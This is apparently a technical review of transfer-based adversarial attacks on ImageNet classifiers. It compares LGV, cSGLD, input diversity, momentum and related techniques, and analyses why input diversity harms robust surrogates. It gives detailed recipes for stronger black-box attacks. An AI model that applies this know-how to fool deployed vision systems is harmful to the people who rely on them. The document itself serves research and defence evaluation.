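Whether the rival techniques' gains add up depends on the pair. DI and momentum add 24 and 5 points separately and 31 together, slightly more than their sum. DI and the Skip Gradient Method add 24 and 16 points separately but only 29 together, so their effects overlap substantially. All three techniques together average 57.4%, 13.5 points below LGV alone.

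The set-up gives LGV an advantage, because Gubri and colleagues chose its learning rate by testing candidates against the same eight target networks, though on separate images. An attacker without access to the targets could not do this. The advantage is probably small, since LGV works well over a wide range of learning rates.

### The margin of 1.8 to 59.9 points

According to the paper's abstract, LGV alone outperforms all four techniques and their combinations "by 1.8 to 59.9 percentage points". This range covers LGV's lead over every competitor, including the weakest, on every target and under two kinds of perturbation budget, so it doesn't measure the lead over the strongest competitor.

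The paper's text reports that LGV leads single techniques by 10.1 to 59.9 points (35.6 on average) and combinations by 1.8 to 55.4 points (26.6 on average). These figures appear beside the table of $L_\infty$ results, but no lead in that table exceeds 49.2 points. The larger leads come from the appendix, where Gubri and colleagues repeat the experiment with an $L_2$ budget of 3 (on pixel values scaled from 0 to 1).

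The 59.9 is LGV's lead in percentage points over momentum alone on Inception-v1, where the $L_2$ success rates are 71.8% and 12.0% (the rounded rates differ by 59.8). Momentum makes the attack worse under this budget, so the top of the range compares LGV with a method weaker than the plain attack, which succeeds 13.6% of the time on the same target.

The two averages also pool both budgets. Computed from the $L_\infty$ table alone, they are 33.9 points against single techniques and 22.5 against combinations.

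A more useful measure is LGV's lead over the best rival on each target, whether that rival is a single technique or a combination. In percentage points, these leads are:

| Budget | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ResNeXt-50 | WideResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v1 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $L_\infty$ | 14.2 | 18.6 | 15.0 | 12.1 | 18.4 | 11.8 | 16.0 | 1.7 |
| $L_2$ | 14.1 | 22.1 | 16.9 | 14.7 | 25.8 | 23.4 | 31.3 | 17.0 |

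The average lead over the best of nine alternatives is 13.5 points under $L_\infty$ and 20.7 under $L_2$. Both figures are much lower than the top of the headline range, but they are still large.

Inception-v3 under $L_\infty$ is the exception. LGV leads by 1.7 points there, which is evidently the same gap that the abstract gives as 1.8, with the difference due to rounding. The paper's introduction gives the lower end of the range of leads as 3.1. The standard deviations across the three runs are 1.9 points for LGV and 1.6 for the best rival, so the two are practically tied. LGV's learning rate was also not the best for this target.

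"All combinations" also needs qualifying, because the comparison includes nine of the 15 possible sets of one or more of the four techniques. Gubri and colleagues tested the nine that earlier papers had already used. The missing six all combine ghost networks with DI or the Skip Gradient Method. Ghost networks and DI might work well together on a single network, since one varies the model and the other varies the image, so the best possible rival may be somewhat stronger than the best one in the table.

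### What the rivals add to LGV

The attacker doesn't have to choose between LGV and the rival techniques, because each of them can also be applied to the LGV networks. The table gives the change in $L_\infty$ success compared with LGV alone, in percentage points:

| Added to LGV | ResNet-50 | ResNet-152 | ResNeXt-50 | WideResNet-50 | DenseNet-201 | VGG-19 | Inception-v1 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
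| Momentum | +1.7 | +3.2 | +3.3 | +4.5 | +3.9 | +3.8 | +2.6 | +2.1 |
| Ghost networks | −1.2 | −2.5 | −2.9 | −2.6 | −2.4 | −1.2 | −1.9 | −0.9 |
| Ghost networks, momentum | +1.0 | +1.7 | +1.6 | +2.3 | +1.1 | +3.4 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
| Skip Gradient | −8.5 | −10.7 | −10.2 | −9.3 | −8.7 | +1.2 | +3.4 | +6.4 |
| Skip Gradient, momentum | −6.3 | −8.4 | −7.0 | −6.5 | −6.6 | +4.5 | +6.6 | +8.9 |
| DI | −1.6 | −1.1 | +0.4 | −0.3 | +5.6 | +8.4 | +13.4 | +13.6 |
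| DI, momentum | +1.5 | +4.1 | +5.9 | +6.3 | +13.0 | +14.4 | +20.5 | +20.1 |
| DI, Skip Gradient | −11.1 | −13.0 | −10.9 | −11.4 | −7.2 | +4.0 | +8.9 | +12.4 |
| DI, Skip Gradient, momentum | −7.7 | −9.1 | −6.5 | −6.5 | −2.9 | +8.8 | +14.0 | +17.6 |

DI's effect on LGV depends on the target. On the ResNet family, DI changes LGV's success rate by less than 2 points in either direction, although it adds 27 to 31 points to the plain attack on the same targets. On the two Inception networks, it adds more than 13 points to LGV's success rate.

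LGV already fools ResNet-152 85.5% of the time, which leaves room for only 14.5 of the 26.8 points that DI usually adds. This ceiling accounts for only part of the lost gain on the ResNet family, where DI adds nothing. On these models, LGV seems to have already corrected whatever DI corrects on a single network.

On Inception-v3, where LGV is weakest, the combined gain is larger than the sum of the separate gains. LGV alone adds 20.0 points to the plain attack's success rate, and DI with momentum adds 14.1. Together they add 40.1 points, bringing the success rate to 45.4%. On Inception-v1, the combined gain is 68.2 points, close to the separate gains' sum of 70.3.

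On all eight targets, adding both DI and momentum to LGV also raises success by more than the sum of their separate effects. With DI, each step uses a different network and often a different version of the picture, so successive gradients probably vary more, and momentum has more noise to average out. That would explain the pattern, though no experiment in the paper tests it.

Under the $L_2$ budget, however, momentum lowers LGV's success on every target, including by 11.7 points on Inception-v3. DI again changes little on the ResNet family and adds 4.3, 5.7, 10.4 and 16.2 points on the other four targets. An attacker can therefore expect adding DI to LGV to help on architectures outside the ResNet family under either budget, but momentum is worth adding only under $L_\infty$.

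Adding ghost networks to LGV lowers its success a little on every target. Adding them to LGV with momentum also lowers success on every target, and both results hold under $L_2$. The individual drops are often no larger than the spread between runs, but a drop in all 32 comparisons is unlikely to be chance, even though the comparisons share networks and images.

The Skip Gradient Method hurts LGV the most, lowering its success rate by 8.5 to 10.7 points on the ResNet family and DenseNet-201. It helps on VGG-19 and the Inception networks, but when LGV is already combined with DI, adding it lowers success on all eight targets, with or without momentum. Under $L_2$, it lowers LGV's success rate on every target even without DI.

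### The same techniques on cSGLD

The 2020 paper on cSGLD, which collects weights from several separate regions during a long cyclical training run, has a similar experiment. Gubri and colleagues trained one ordinary ResNet-50 and one cSGLD surrogate for 135 epochs each, then attacked both with and without the same four techniques. They used the same $L_\infty$ budget of 4/255 and 50 steps, and 5,000 pictures. Two of the five targets, MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0, are compact networks with designs quite unlike ResNet-50. The $L_\infty$ success rates in percent include:

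| Surrogate and technique | ResNet-50 | ResNeXt-50 | DenseNet-121 | MNASNet | EfficientNet-B0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network, plain | 47.8 | 32.3 | 23.4 | 22.5 | 12.8 |
| One network, ghost networks | 67.0 | 46.7 | 32.6 | 31.1 | 17.7 |
| One network, Skip Gradient | 66.4 | 51.6 | 39.1 | 45.6 | 30.7 |
| One network, DI | 76.6 | 62.6 | 50.2 | 49.3 | 32.6 |
| One network, DI, momentum | 82.5 | 69.7 | 57.8 | 56.0 | 38.6 |
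| cSGLD, plain | 78.7 | 65.1 | 61.5 | 51.8 | 31.1 |
| cSGLD, momentum | 82.9 | 70.4 | 66.4 | 56.7 | 36.0 |
| cSGLD, ghost networks | 87.3 | 76.0 | 71.7 | 61.5 | 37.2 |
| cSGLD, Skip Gradient | 81.4 | 69.9 | 65.2 | 71.7 | 52.2 |
| cSGLD, DI | 90.0 | 82.1 | 81.2 | 74.5 | 53.5 |
| cSGLD, DI, momentum | 94.0 | 87.7 | 86.8 | 81.1 | 60.9 |

The gap between DI and cSGLD is much smaller than the gap between DI and LGV. Plain cSGLD beats DI by 2 to 3 points on three targets and by 11 on DenseNet-121, but loses by 1.5 on EfficientNet-B0. DI with momentum on one ordinary network beats plain cSGLD on four of the five targets. When both use momentum, cSGLD is again ahead on four targets, but by less than a point on three of them.

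Gubri and colleagues report that plain cSGLD beats the test-time techniques on one network in 105 of 120 cases. The cases cover ImageNet and CIFAR-10, both kinds of budget, and three techniques (DI, ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method), each with and without momentum. Two-thirds of the cases therefore don't involve DI, which accounts for six of cSGLD's seven losses on ImageNet. The count supports the claim that cSGLD usually beats a test-time technique picked at random, but it is weaker evidence of how cSGLD compares with the best one.

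LGV and cSGLD can be roughly compared on ResNet-50 and ResNeXt-50, which are targets in both papers. The baselines are similar, and the DI results differ by at most 3 points. LGV reaches 95.4% and 83.7% on these targets after 140 epochs of training, while cSGLD reaches 78.7% and 65.1% after 135. A longer cSGLD run of 225 epochs reaches 90.8% on ResNet-50. LGV therefore seems to be the stronger surrogate on these targets for a similar amount of training, but the two papers used different images.

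DI also combines well with cSGLD. It adds 11 points on ResNet-50, 17 to 20 on ResNeXt-50 and DenseNet-121, and more than 22 on the two compact networks. As with LGV, it adds least on the surrogate's own architecture. The combined gain of cSGLD and DI is smaller than the sum of their separate gains on the four easier targets, but slightly larger on EfficientNet-B0, the hardest (40.7 points compared with 38.2).

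The results for momentum are also consistent across the experiments. Momentum raises cSGLD's success rate by 4 to 5 points on every target under $L_\infty$ but lowers it by 2 to 5 points under $L_2$. Under $L_\infty$, DI with momentum is the best addition to cSGLD on all five targets and to LGV on seven of eight. On the eighth, ResNet-50, momentum alone is 0.2 points better.

The Skip Gradient Method again helps most on targets unlike the surrogate. It adds 3 to 5 points to cSGLD on the first three targets and 20 to 21 on the compact networks. Under $L_2$, it subtracts 2 to 5 points on the first three and adds 12 to 13 on the compact networks.

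The clear difference between the two weight-space methods is in how ghost networks affect them. On every target, ghost networks lower LGV's success but raise cSGLD's by 6 to 11 points.

Gubri and colleagues report that cSGLD improves the results of test-time techniques by 3.8 to 56.2 points. The upper end matches the plain $L_2$ attack on CIFAR-10, whose success rate rises from 34.4% with one network to 90.7% with cSGLD. According to the paper's appendix, about 59% of that ordinary network's gradients on clean images are so small that the software treats them as zero, compared with 3% for cSGLD. An attacker can't follow a zero gradient, so much of this gain comes from cSGLD providing usable gradients where the single network had none. On ImageNet, such gradients are very rare with either surrogate, and cSGLD improves results by 10.7 to 41.7 points.

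### Are the other model changes poor copies of LGV?

Gubri and colleagues explain the results on LGV by what each technique varies. They believe ghost networks and the Skip Gradient Method are "cheap and bad proxies for local weight geometry". LGV samples nearby weights directly, so adding a crude imitation contributes nothing and distorts the gradient. DI, in their view, captures invariances to input changes that different architectures learn, which 40 copies of ResNet-50 cannot provide. Momentum smooths the steps, which LGV doesn't do either.

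For ghost networks, the cSGLD results fit this account well. Gubri's doctoral thesis, *What Matters in Model Training to Transfer Adversarial Examples* (2023), measures separately how much cSGLD gains from visiting more regions and from collecting more weights in each. On CIFAR-10, success rose markedly as cSGLD visited its first five regions. Collecting ten sets of weights per region instead of one made little difference, and success stayed between 91.75% and 93.5% under $L_\infty$. If cSGLD explores each region poorly, ghost networks can add local variety that LGV's networks already have.

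A crude imitation of local sampling adds up to 11 points, yet ten times as many real samples add almost nothing. This is probably because cSGLD saves its weights while the learning rate is low, so sets from the same region are too alike. Another result in the thesis supports this explanation. On CIFAR-10, a surrogate made by averaging weights from one region succeeded 70.5% of the time, and sampling from a Gaussian fitted around that average raised the rate to 92.4%. Local variety can evidently help a great deal if the samples are spread widely enough.

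Ghost networks may also harm LGV simply because the disturbance is too strong. The experiment used the strength meant for an ordinary ResNet-50, but LGV's networks are already less accurate, so they may tolerate less disturbance. LGV's own deviations similarly did harm when applied at full size around an ordinary network. Running LGV with weaker ghost networks would show whether they are redundant or just too strong.

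The account fits the Skip Gradient Method less well. If the method only imitated LGV's sampling, it should add little on any target, as ghost networks do. But under $L_\infty$ it lowers LGV's results by about 10 points on some targets and raises them by up to 6 on others. A milder form of the same split appears without LGV. With one ordinary network as the surrogate and DI and momentum already in use, the Skip Gradient Method adds at most 3 points on the ResNet family and DenseNet-201, but 4 to 9 on VGG-19 and the Inception networks. So the split seems to come from the method itself rather than from a clash with LGV.

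The target's similarity to ResNet-50 predicts the method's effect better than whether the target has skip connections. The five targets on which the method hurts LGV all have skip connections, while VGG-19 and the two Inception networks have none. But MNASNet and EfficientNet-B0 also have them, and these two targets gain the most when the method is added to cSGLD. Perhaps weighting the surrogate's skip connections more heavily removes some of the gradient detail that ResNet-50 shares with similar networks, which weakens the attack on those networks.

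The explanation accounts for DI's large gains on Inception-v1 and Inception-v3, but DI can also help against another ResNet-50, where it adds 30 points to a single network, 11 to cSGLD and nothing to LGV. DI seems to keep the attack from fitting one particular set of weights, which LGV does better, and from fitting the ResNet-50 design, which no collection of ResNet-50s can do. The first benefit shrinks as the surrogate improves, while the second remains.

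In the LGV paper, Gubri and colleagues argue from their results that input diversity matters less as an explanation of transfer, and that the variety of surrogate models matters most. The results on the ResNet family support this conclusion, but those on Inception-v3 limit it, because there adding DI and momentum to LGV raises success by 20.1 points, as much as LGV itself adds to the plain attack.

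## Why does the same transformation help one surrogate and harm another?

The effect of adding DI to LGV depends on the target, but DI's effect also depends on the surrogate. DI usually weakens the attack when the surrogate is robust. Jiang and Chen (2026) showed this in *The Scissors Effect* by changing only the surrogate.

Their main experiment ran the momentum attack with and without DI on 1,000 ImageNet pictures, with a budget of 16/255 and ten steps of 2/255. DI was the shrinking version, applied at every step with random sizes from 201 to 224 pixels. Both surrogates were ResNet-50s, one standard and one adversarially trained with a budget of 4/255. All four targets had standard training. The success rates in percent were:

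| Target | Standard surrogate | Standard surrogate, DI | Robust surrogate | Robust surrogate, DI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 51.9 | 66.5 | 86.0 | 80.9 |
| ViT-B | 34.9 | 49.2 | 82.3 | 75.5 |
| Swin-B | 40.9 | 54.1 | 68.6 | 55.5 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 48.3 | 64.6 | 66.9 | 50.7 |
| Average | 44.0 | 58.6 | 76.0 | 65.7 |

DI raises the attack's success rate by 14.6 points with the standard surrogate and lowers it by 10.3 with the robust one. As the probability of transforming the image increases, success rises with the standard surrogate and falls with the robust one.

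DI shrinks the robust surrogate's average lead from 32 points to 7. On ConvNeXt-B, a convolutional network with some features of a transformer, the standard surrogate is 14 points stronger when both use DI, but the robust surrogate without DI gives the best result of all four attacks.

These rates count every picture, including those that a target mislabels before any attack. When Jiang and Chen counted only pictures that the targets labelled correctly, both effects were larger, at +18.0 and −12.3 points.

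### How robust does the surrogate have to be?

A standard and a robust network can differ in more than robustness, so Jiang and Chen used a public series of ResNet-50s trained with the same method but different budgets. They attacked two targets with 500 pictures. The table shows success rates in percent and the change from DI in percentage points.

| Training budget | Swin-B, no DI | Swin-B, DI | Change | ViT-B, no DI | ViT-B, DI | Change |
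|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (standard) | 41.2 | 54.2 | +13.0 | 34.4 | 50.4 | +16.0 |
| 0.5/255 | 88.4 | 82.9 | −5.5 | 91.8 | 91.1 | −0.7 |
| 1/255 | 86.0 | 79.1 | −6.9 | 90.0 | 90.1 | +0.1 |
| 2/255 | 78.4 | 65.9 | −12.5 | 87.8 | 82.1 | −5.7 |
| 4/255 | 62.2 | 51.3 | −10.9 | 78.8 | 71.4 | −7.4 |
| 8/255 | 44.4 | 37.8 | −6.6 | 62.6 | 52.9 | −9.7 |

On Swin-B, DI is already harmful at the smallest training budget, 0.5/255. On ViT-B, its effect at the two smallest budgets is too close to zero to tell whether it helps or harms, and clear harm begins at 2/255. The exact budget at which DI becomes harmful therefore depends on the target.

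On Swin-B, DI reduces the number of successful examples by 16% at 2/255, 18% at 4/255 and 15% at 8/255. The absolute drop is smaller above 2/255 mostly because fewer examples succeed there even without DI.

In the columns without DI, a very small training budget more than doubles the success rate, and larger budgets then reduce it again. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2023) explains this peak with two properties of the surrogate. These are smoothness, measured by the curvature of the loss with respect to the input image, and gradient similarity, the cosine of the angle between the surrogate's gradient and the target's. As the training budget grows, the surrogate becomes smoother, which helps transfer, but its gradient similarity to a standard target falls. The gain in smoothness outweighs the loss of similarity at small budgets but not at large ones.

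Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradient similarity falls because adversarial examples differ from natural images, so a surrogate trained on them learns from a different distribution than the target does. To test this, they trained surrogates with other changes to the data, including mixup, CutMix and CutOut. All reduced gradient similarity, usually more at higher strength, and made transfer worse. Mixing images can therefore help transfer when the attacker does it while computing the adversarial example, as in Admix, but hurt transfer when it is done while training the surrogate.

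### Other surrogates, targets and attacks

The reversal occurs with more than one training recipe. Jiang and Chen tested five robust surrogates, made with four recipes, against Swin-B and ConvNeXt-B, and DI lowered attack success in every case. Success fell by 11 to 19 points for the two ResNet-50s, and by 4 to 7 points for a vision transformer, a ConvNeXt and a transformer with convolutional first layers. The 10-point drop in the main experiment is therefore not typical of robust surrogates.

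Similarity between surrogate and target doesn't explain the reversal either. With a robust ResNet-50 as the surrogate and a standard one as the target, DI lowered the success rate from 88.8% to 77.2%. With a standard ResNet-50 as the surrogate and two robust ones as targets, DI raised it by just over a percentage point. Targeted attacks showed the same reversal, though they rarely succeeded. Against Inception-v3, for example, DI raised the rate from 0.6% to 1.2% with the standard surrogate and lowered it from 5.2% to 3.6% with the robust one.

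DI helps the standard surrogate and hurts the robust one at both 4/255 and 16/255, but the attack budget changes which surrogate is better. At 4/255, the budget of the LGV experiments, DI raised success with the standard surrogate from 32.5% to 47.1% and lowered it with the robust one from 34.9% to 32.0%. The standard surrogate with DI is 12 points ahead of the robust surrogate without DI at this budget, but 17 points behind at 16/255.

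#### The panel of ten attacks

DI might matter less when an attack already includes a strong transformation, as many do. Jiang and Chen added DI to ten existing attacks. It made little difference with the standard surrogate, though it helped nine of them. With the robust surrogate, it harmed all ten. The largest loss was 15.6 points, for spectrum simulation, the only attack that DI did not help on the standard surrogate.

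If DI had no effect and the ten results were independent, ten losses out of ten would occur about once in a thousand tries. But Jiang and Chen warn that the results are not independent. The attacks use the same surrogates and pictures, and many are variations on each other, so if DI fails on a picture with one attack, it is likely to fail on that picture with others. Jiang and Chen therefore estimate the pattern's strength from a test that keeps all the results for a picture together, and from an average over the attacks.

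The panel used a different attack library from the main experiment, and success rates depend heavily on the library. With nominally the same settings, the momentum attack from the robust surrogate to Swin-B succeeded 68.6% of the time in one library and 42.2% in the other. That gap is twice the effect of DI on the same pair, so only comparisons within one library are meaningful.

### Resizing or moving the picture?

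DI does two things at once, since padding a resized picture also moves it. Jiang and Chen separated them in a two-factor experiment, which runs the attack with neither change, with each one alone and with both. They used two standard and four robust surrogates, three targets and 1,000 pictures. The average success rates in percent were:

| Surrogates | Neither | Resizing | Translation | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
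| Standard | 47.3 | 53.0 | 57.1 | 60.2 |
| Robust | 73.5 | 64.0 | 71.4 | 61.5 |

The main effect of resizing or translation is its average effect with and without the other. On standard surrogates, resizing adds 5.7 points alone and 3.1 with translation, an average of 4.4. Translation adds 9.8 points alone and 7.2 with resizing, an average of 8.5. On robust surrogates, resizing subtracts 9.7 points on average and translation subtracts 2.3.

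Resizing therefore does about four times as much harm as translation on robust surrogates, where even translation alone does slight harm. On standard surrogates, translation provides most of the benefit, and an attacker would lose only 3 points by leaving out resizing.

The experiment required a version of DI that enlarges the picture, because the shrinking version can move the picture only after shrinking it. The enlarging version also does more harm. With complete DI, robust surrogates lose 14.2 points when the picture is enlarged by up to 10%, compared with 9.1 points when it is shrunk by up to 10%.

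Resizing computes each new pixel from several old ones, which blurs fine detail. On robust surrogates, DI lowers success by 10.4 points with the usual bilinear interpolation, but by only 5.1 with bicubic interpolation, which keeps more fine detail. On standard surrogates, the choice changes DI's gain by less than 2 points. This suggests that blurring causes much of the harm on robust surrogates. The results for translation smoothing, which blurs the gradient directly, are consistent with this. In attacks from the robust ResNet-50 on Swin-B, it lowered success from 67.6% to 49.2%, a larger drop than DI caused.

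### Noise in the gradient

Jiang and Chen explain the reversal as a trade-off between variance and bias. On a standard network, even an imperceptible change to the picture changes the gradient's direction. They treat this unstable part of the gradient as noise and the stable part as signal. Averaging over transformed pictures reduces variance by canceling some of the noise. But a transformed picture also has a somewhat different gradient from the original, and this shift, the bias, remains however many copies the attacker averages. Averaging helps when it removes more error from noise than the shift adds. Adversarial training teaches a network to give stable answers under small changes, so its gradient usually has little noise left for averaging to remove.

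Both quantities come from averaging 20 transformed gradients per picture. The signal-to-noise ratio is for the ordinary gradient. The variance column gives the noise left after averaging divided by the noise in one ordinary gradient, so a value below 1 means that averaging reduced the noise. The shift is the distance between the averaged and ordinary gradients, as a fraction of the ordinary gradient's length. The last column gives the change in attack success rate on Swin-B, in percentage points.

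| Surrogate | Signal-to-noise ratio | Variance | Shift | DI's effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard | 1.0 | 0.057 | 0.93 | +13.0 |
| ResNet-50, robust (2/255) | 51.6 | 1.79 | 0.96 | −12.5 |
| ResNet-50, robust (4/255, main experiment) | 37.3 | 1.38 | 0.92 | −12.3 |
| ResNet-50, robust (8/255) | 0.4 | 0.027 | 0.95 | −6.6 |
| ConvNeXt-B, robust | 815 | 11.4 | 0.71 | −5.5 |
| Transformer with convolutional first layers, robust | 1,517 | 17.4 | 0.61 | −4.5 |
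| ViT-B, robust (8/255) | 6,502 | 134.5 | 0.59 | −6.1 |

The first three rows fit the account well. The shift is almost the same for all three networks, but averaging removes 94% of the noise on the standard one. It adds noise on the two robust ones because the random transformations themselves make the gradient vary. Across the study's 15 surrogates, averaging reduced variance on all six standard networks and increased it on eight of the nine robust ones.

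Within the robust group, the variance doesn't predict how much DI harms a network. The last three networks have the least noise, so averaging can help them least, yet DI harms them less than it harms most of the robust ResNet-50s. This may be because their gradients also shift less.

The measurement also doesn't match DI, because it averages 20 copies while DI uses one per step. Without the averaging, every value in the variance column would be 20 times as large, or 1.14 for the standard ResNet-50. A single transformed gradient is then slightly noisier than an ordinary one, so the benefit has to come from momentum, which combines gradients across steps. Jiang and Chen therefore present the measurement as a difference between the two kinds of gradient, not as a breakdown of the attack's gains and losses.

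They also checked whether DI turns the surrogate's gradient towards the target's. At the clean picture, it did for all three standard pairs of surrogate and target. It turned the gradient slightly away for eight of nine robust pairs, but most of these changes were too small to distinguish from zero. The evidence is stronger over the whole attack, where they recorded the alignment at each of the ten steps. On all eight pairs they tested, DI changed the average alignment and the attack's success in the same direction.

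Zhang and colleagues report a similar effect when the attacker samples around the surrogate's weights instead of around the image. They found that starting LGV from a single surrogate that already transfers very well may make transfer worse.

### When should averaging pay?

Jiang and Chen turn the account into a formula. They write the surrogate's gradient as $\mu+\eta$, where $\mu$ is the signal and $\eta$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in each of the $n$ pixel values. The signal-to-noise ratio is

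$$\rho=\frac{\lVert\mu\rVert^2}{n\sigma^2}.$$

Resizing is a matrix $R$ that acts on the gradient, and the attacker averages $m$ transformed copies. Three numbers describe the result:

- $c$ is the cosine of the angle between the signal before and after resizing. It equals 1 if resizing leaves the signal's direction alone.
- $g=\lVert R\mu\rVert^2/\lVert\mu\rVert^2$ is the share of the signal's strength that remains.
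- $k=\mathrm{tr}(RR^\top)/(nm)$ is the share of the noise that remains after resizing and averaging.

The attack does best if it moves along $\mu$, which the model assumes is also the direction that fools the target. The alignment with that direction, on a scale where 1 is perfect, is

$$A_{\text{plain}}=\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1+\rho}},\qquad A_{\text{DI}}=\frac{c}{\sqrt{1+k/(g\rho)}}.$$

More signal improves both, but $A_{\text{DI}}$ can never exceed $c$. Setting the two equal gives the crossover:

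$$\rho^*=\frac{c^2-k/g}{1-c^2}.$$

DI helps below $\rho^*$ and does harm above it, provided that $k/g<c^2<1$. With $c=0.95$ and $k/g=0.1$,

$$\rho^*=\frac{0.9025-0.1}{1-0.9025}=\frac{0.8025}{0.0975}\approx 8.2.$$

The quantity $\rho/(1+\rho)$ puts the ratio $\rho$ on a scale from 0 to 1 and measures how well two independent noisy gradients agree. On this scale, the threshold $\rho=8.2$ becomes $8.2/9.2\approx0.89$.

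With these values, a surrogate with $\rho=1$, like the standard ResNet-50, has an alignment of 0.71 without DI and 0.91 with it. At $\rho=37$, the value for the main robust surrogate, the alignment is 0.99 without DI and 0.95 with it. Without noise, DI can only lower the alignment from 1 to $c$. Jiang and Chen concede that this last result is close to true by definition, but the formula also shows that there is a single crossover between DI raising the alignment and lowering it.

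The values in this example favor DI far more than real ones do. On the standard ResNet-50, Jiang and Chen measured $c$ at about 0.39 and $k/g$ at about 0.12. With a correction for the randomness of the transformation, these values give a threshold of 0.027. The network's score is 0.50, so the formula implies that DI should harm it, but DI adds 13 points on Swin-B.

The same thing happened on seven surrogates not used to develop the estimate. The estimate implied that DI would harm all seven, but DI harmed only the two robust ones and raised attack success on the five standard ones by 10 to 23 points.

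The formula fails partly because its constants were estimated with 20 copies per step, while the attack uses one. But recalculating for one copy left only one of the seven surrogates with a crossover. The model also fits badly because it treats resizing as a fixed linear operation on the gradient. On real networks, the part of the transformed gradient that this operation doesn't explain is at least as long as the original gradient. The formula helps show how a reversal could arise, but it gives no usable threshold for a particular surrogate.

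### A gradient-consistency probe

A simpler measurement works better. The attacker computes the surrogate's gradient at the clean picture and at five copies with random noise of at most one pixel level, then averages the cosines of the angles between them:

$$\text{consistency}=\frac15\sum_{i=1}^{5}\cos\Big(\nabla_x L(f_w(x),y),\ \nabla_x L(f_w(x+\xi_i),y)\Big).$$

The standard ResNet-50 scores about 0.65, and most robust networks score 0.98 or more. Jiang and Chen turn DI off if the average score is above 0.92 and otherwise apply it with probability 0.8. They chose the 0.92 threshold from experiments, and it is unrelated to the 0.89 in the example above.

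In tests with one standard surrogate and two robust ones, raising the probability of transforming the image steadily increased attack success on the standard surrogate and steadily reduced it on the robust ones. The best probability was always 0 or 1, so an intermediate setting would not help.

To test the rule, they fixed all its settings and recorded their predictions before attacking with the seven new surrogates. The rule correctly predicted whether the transformation would help or harm each surrogate. But the two robust networks lost only 2.2 and 0.8 points, and the smaller loss could be due to chance.

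The probe takes six gradient evaluations per picture, compared with ten for the whole attack, but the attacker can run it once on 50 pictures and reuse the result. This is also safer than deciding separately for each picture, which turned DI off on 62% of pictures for a standard vision transformer and made the attack 7.4 points weaker.

An attacker who knows how a surrogate was trained doesn't need the probe. Across 27 combinations of network and dataset, the probe was right 21 times, the same number as the simple rule of using DI only on standard surrogates. The probe might be useful for a downloaded network whose training history is unknown, though Jiang and Chen did not test it on one.

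### Cases that don't fit

The effect is much weaker on small images. On CIFAR-10, DI lowered attack success against a standard target by an average of 7.0 points for nine robust surrogates and 0.7 points for the four standard ones. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, DI changed success by only −0.1 to +1.5 points across seven surrogates, and the largest gain was on a robust one. The probe's rule was right for only three of the seven.

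On CIFAR-10, the robust surrogates lost 7.7 points when the picture was shrunk by at most one pixel and 8.1 points when it was shrunk by up to 40%. This also complicates the idea that blurring causes the harm, because gentler resizing should then do clearly less.

One robust network, a ResNet-50 trained with a budget of 8/255, contradicts this account. Its gradient is as noisy as a standard network's, and averaging removes nearly all of the noise, so DI should help. Instead, DI lowers transfer by 6.6 points on Swin-B and 9.7 on ViT-B. The probe also gives the wrong answer, with a score of 0.80. Jiang and Chen suspect that a ResNet-50 is too small for such demanding training, since its accuracy on clean images falls from 76.1% to 54.5%. That might explain the noisy gradient, but not why removing the noise fails to help.

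DI did the most harm when combined with spectrum simulation, so Jiang and Chen considered whether spectrum simulation smooths the surrogate's gradient, which would make any surrogate behave more like a robust one. They recorded this prediction before measuring gradient agreement on three surrogates under eight attacks. Contrary to the prediction, agreement fell in all 24 measurements. On the main robust surrogate, it fell from 0.97 to between 0.13 and 0.42 with spectrum simulation, to 0.58 with Admix, and to 0.28 with block shuffle and rotation.

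This result is also hard to reconcile with the wider account. If these attacks make a robust surrogate's gradient noisy, DI should again have noise to remove, but it did harm with all ten attacks in the panel. The attacks may also change how much DI shifts the gradient, but nobody has measured that. So the reversal on ImageNet is much better established than any explanation of it.

### Testing defences with robust surrogates

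Robust surrogates matter most for evaluating defences. *Defense That Attacks* compared standard and robust networks as both surrogates and targets, using 2,000 ImageNet images and a perturbation budget of 16. Robust targets correctly labelled 48.09% of the images when the adversarial examples came from standard surrogates, but were surprisingly vulnerable to examples from other robust networks. A defence tested only against standard surrogates may therefore look stronger than it is.

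An evaluator who switches to a robust surrogate but leaves DI on out of habit loses part of the advantage of switching. In Jiang and Chen's main experiment, 34.3% of the examples failed with DI and 24.0% without it, so an evaluator who reported the first figure would overstate the targets' robustness by 10.3 points. Those targets were standard networks, so applying the result to defended ones is an inference, and the size of the error on a real defence could be quite different.

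Choosing the most robust surrogate doesn't reliably improve transfer. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 defended CIFAR-10 networks by how well they withstood a strong white-box attack, and drew one surrogate at random from each tenth of the ranking. The correlations between a surrogate's robustness and how well its examples transferred lay between −0.5 and 0.5 for different attacks, though ten surrogates are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. One possible reason for a weak correlation is that transfer success can rise and then fall as training gets stronger, as it does in the series of ResNet-50s.

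In practice, an evaluator can run standard and robust surrogates, each with and without DI, and report the strongest result. This takes four attacks instead of one, but they need no queries beyond classifying the finished examples. Running all four also covers small budgets, where the standard surrogate with DI was the strongest.

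## Does the ranking hold for newer methods, other targets and equal cost?

In the 2022 comparison by Gubri and colleagues, LGV beat DI on all eight targets, but all eight were standard convolutional networks. Researchers have since published much stronger methods of both kinds. The February 2026 benchmark covers many of them and adds vision transformers and defences as targets. It puts input transformations, changes to the surrogate and attacks on several networks in separate tables. Readers can compare the tables because the images, perturbation budget and number of steps are the same throughout.

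Wang and colleagues warn that such comparisons may mislead, because an attacker can combine methods from different categories. They recommend ranking attacks within a category and studying how categories work together, though their benchmark omits these combinations. The scores still measure how well each method works alone. *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly* had already put more than 30 attacks into one framework in 2023, including input transformations and methods that train a new surrogate.

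### Scores across the tables

The published averages include ResNet-50, the surrogate for most of these attacks. The table also gives averages without it, first for all 12 other networks and then for each network type. Rates are in percent.

| Method | Published average | All 12 other networks | Three convolutional networks | Four transformers | Five defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Momentum alone | 38.3 | 33.1 | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 |
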